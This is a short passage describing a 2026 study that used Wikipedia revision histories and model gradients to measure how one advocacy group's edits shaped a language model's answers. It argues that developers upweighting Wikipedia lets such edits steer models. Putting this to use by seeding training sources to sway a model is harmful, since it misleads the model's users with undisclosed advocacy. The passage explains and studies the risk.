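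*Small edits, large models* (2026) used Wikipedia's revision histories to isolate the changes that one advocacy group had made, then used a model's gradients to estimate how those changes influenced its answers. It concludes that editing Wikipedia is one way to influence models' answers about a cause. Such edits may be accurate, but they have an aim that the article doesn't mention. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training because of its quality, and a model that has learned to rely on the site's name would rely on the advocates' sentences as much as on everyone else's.
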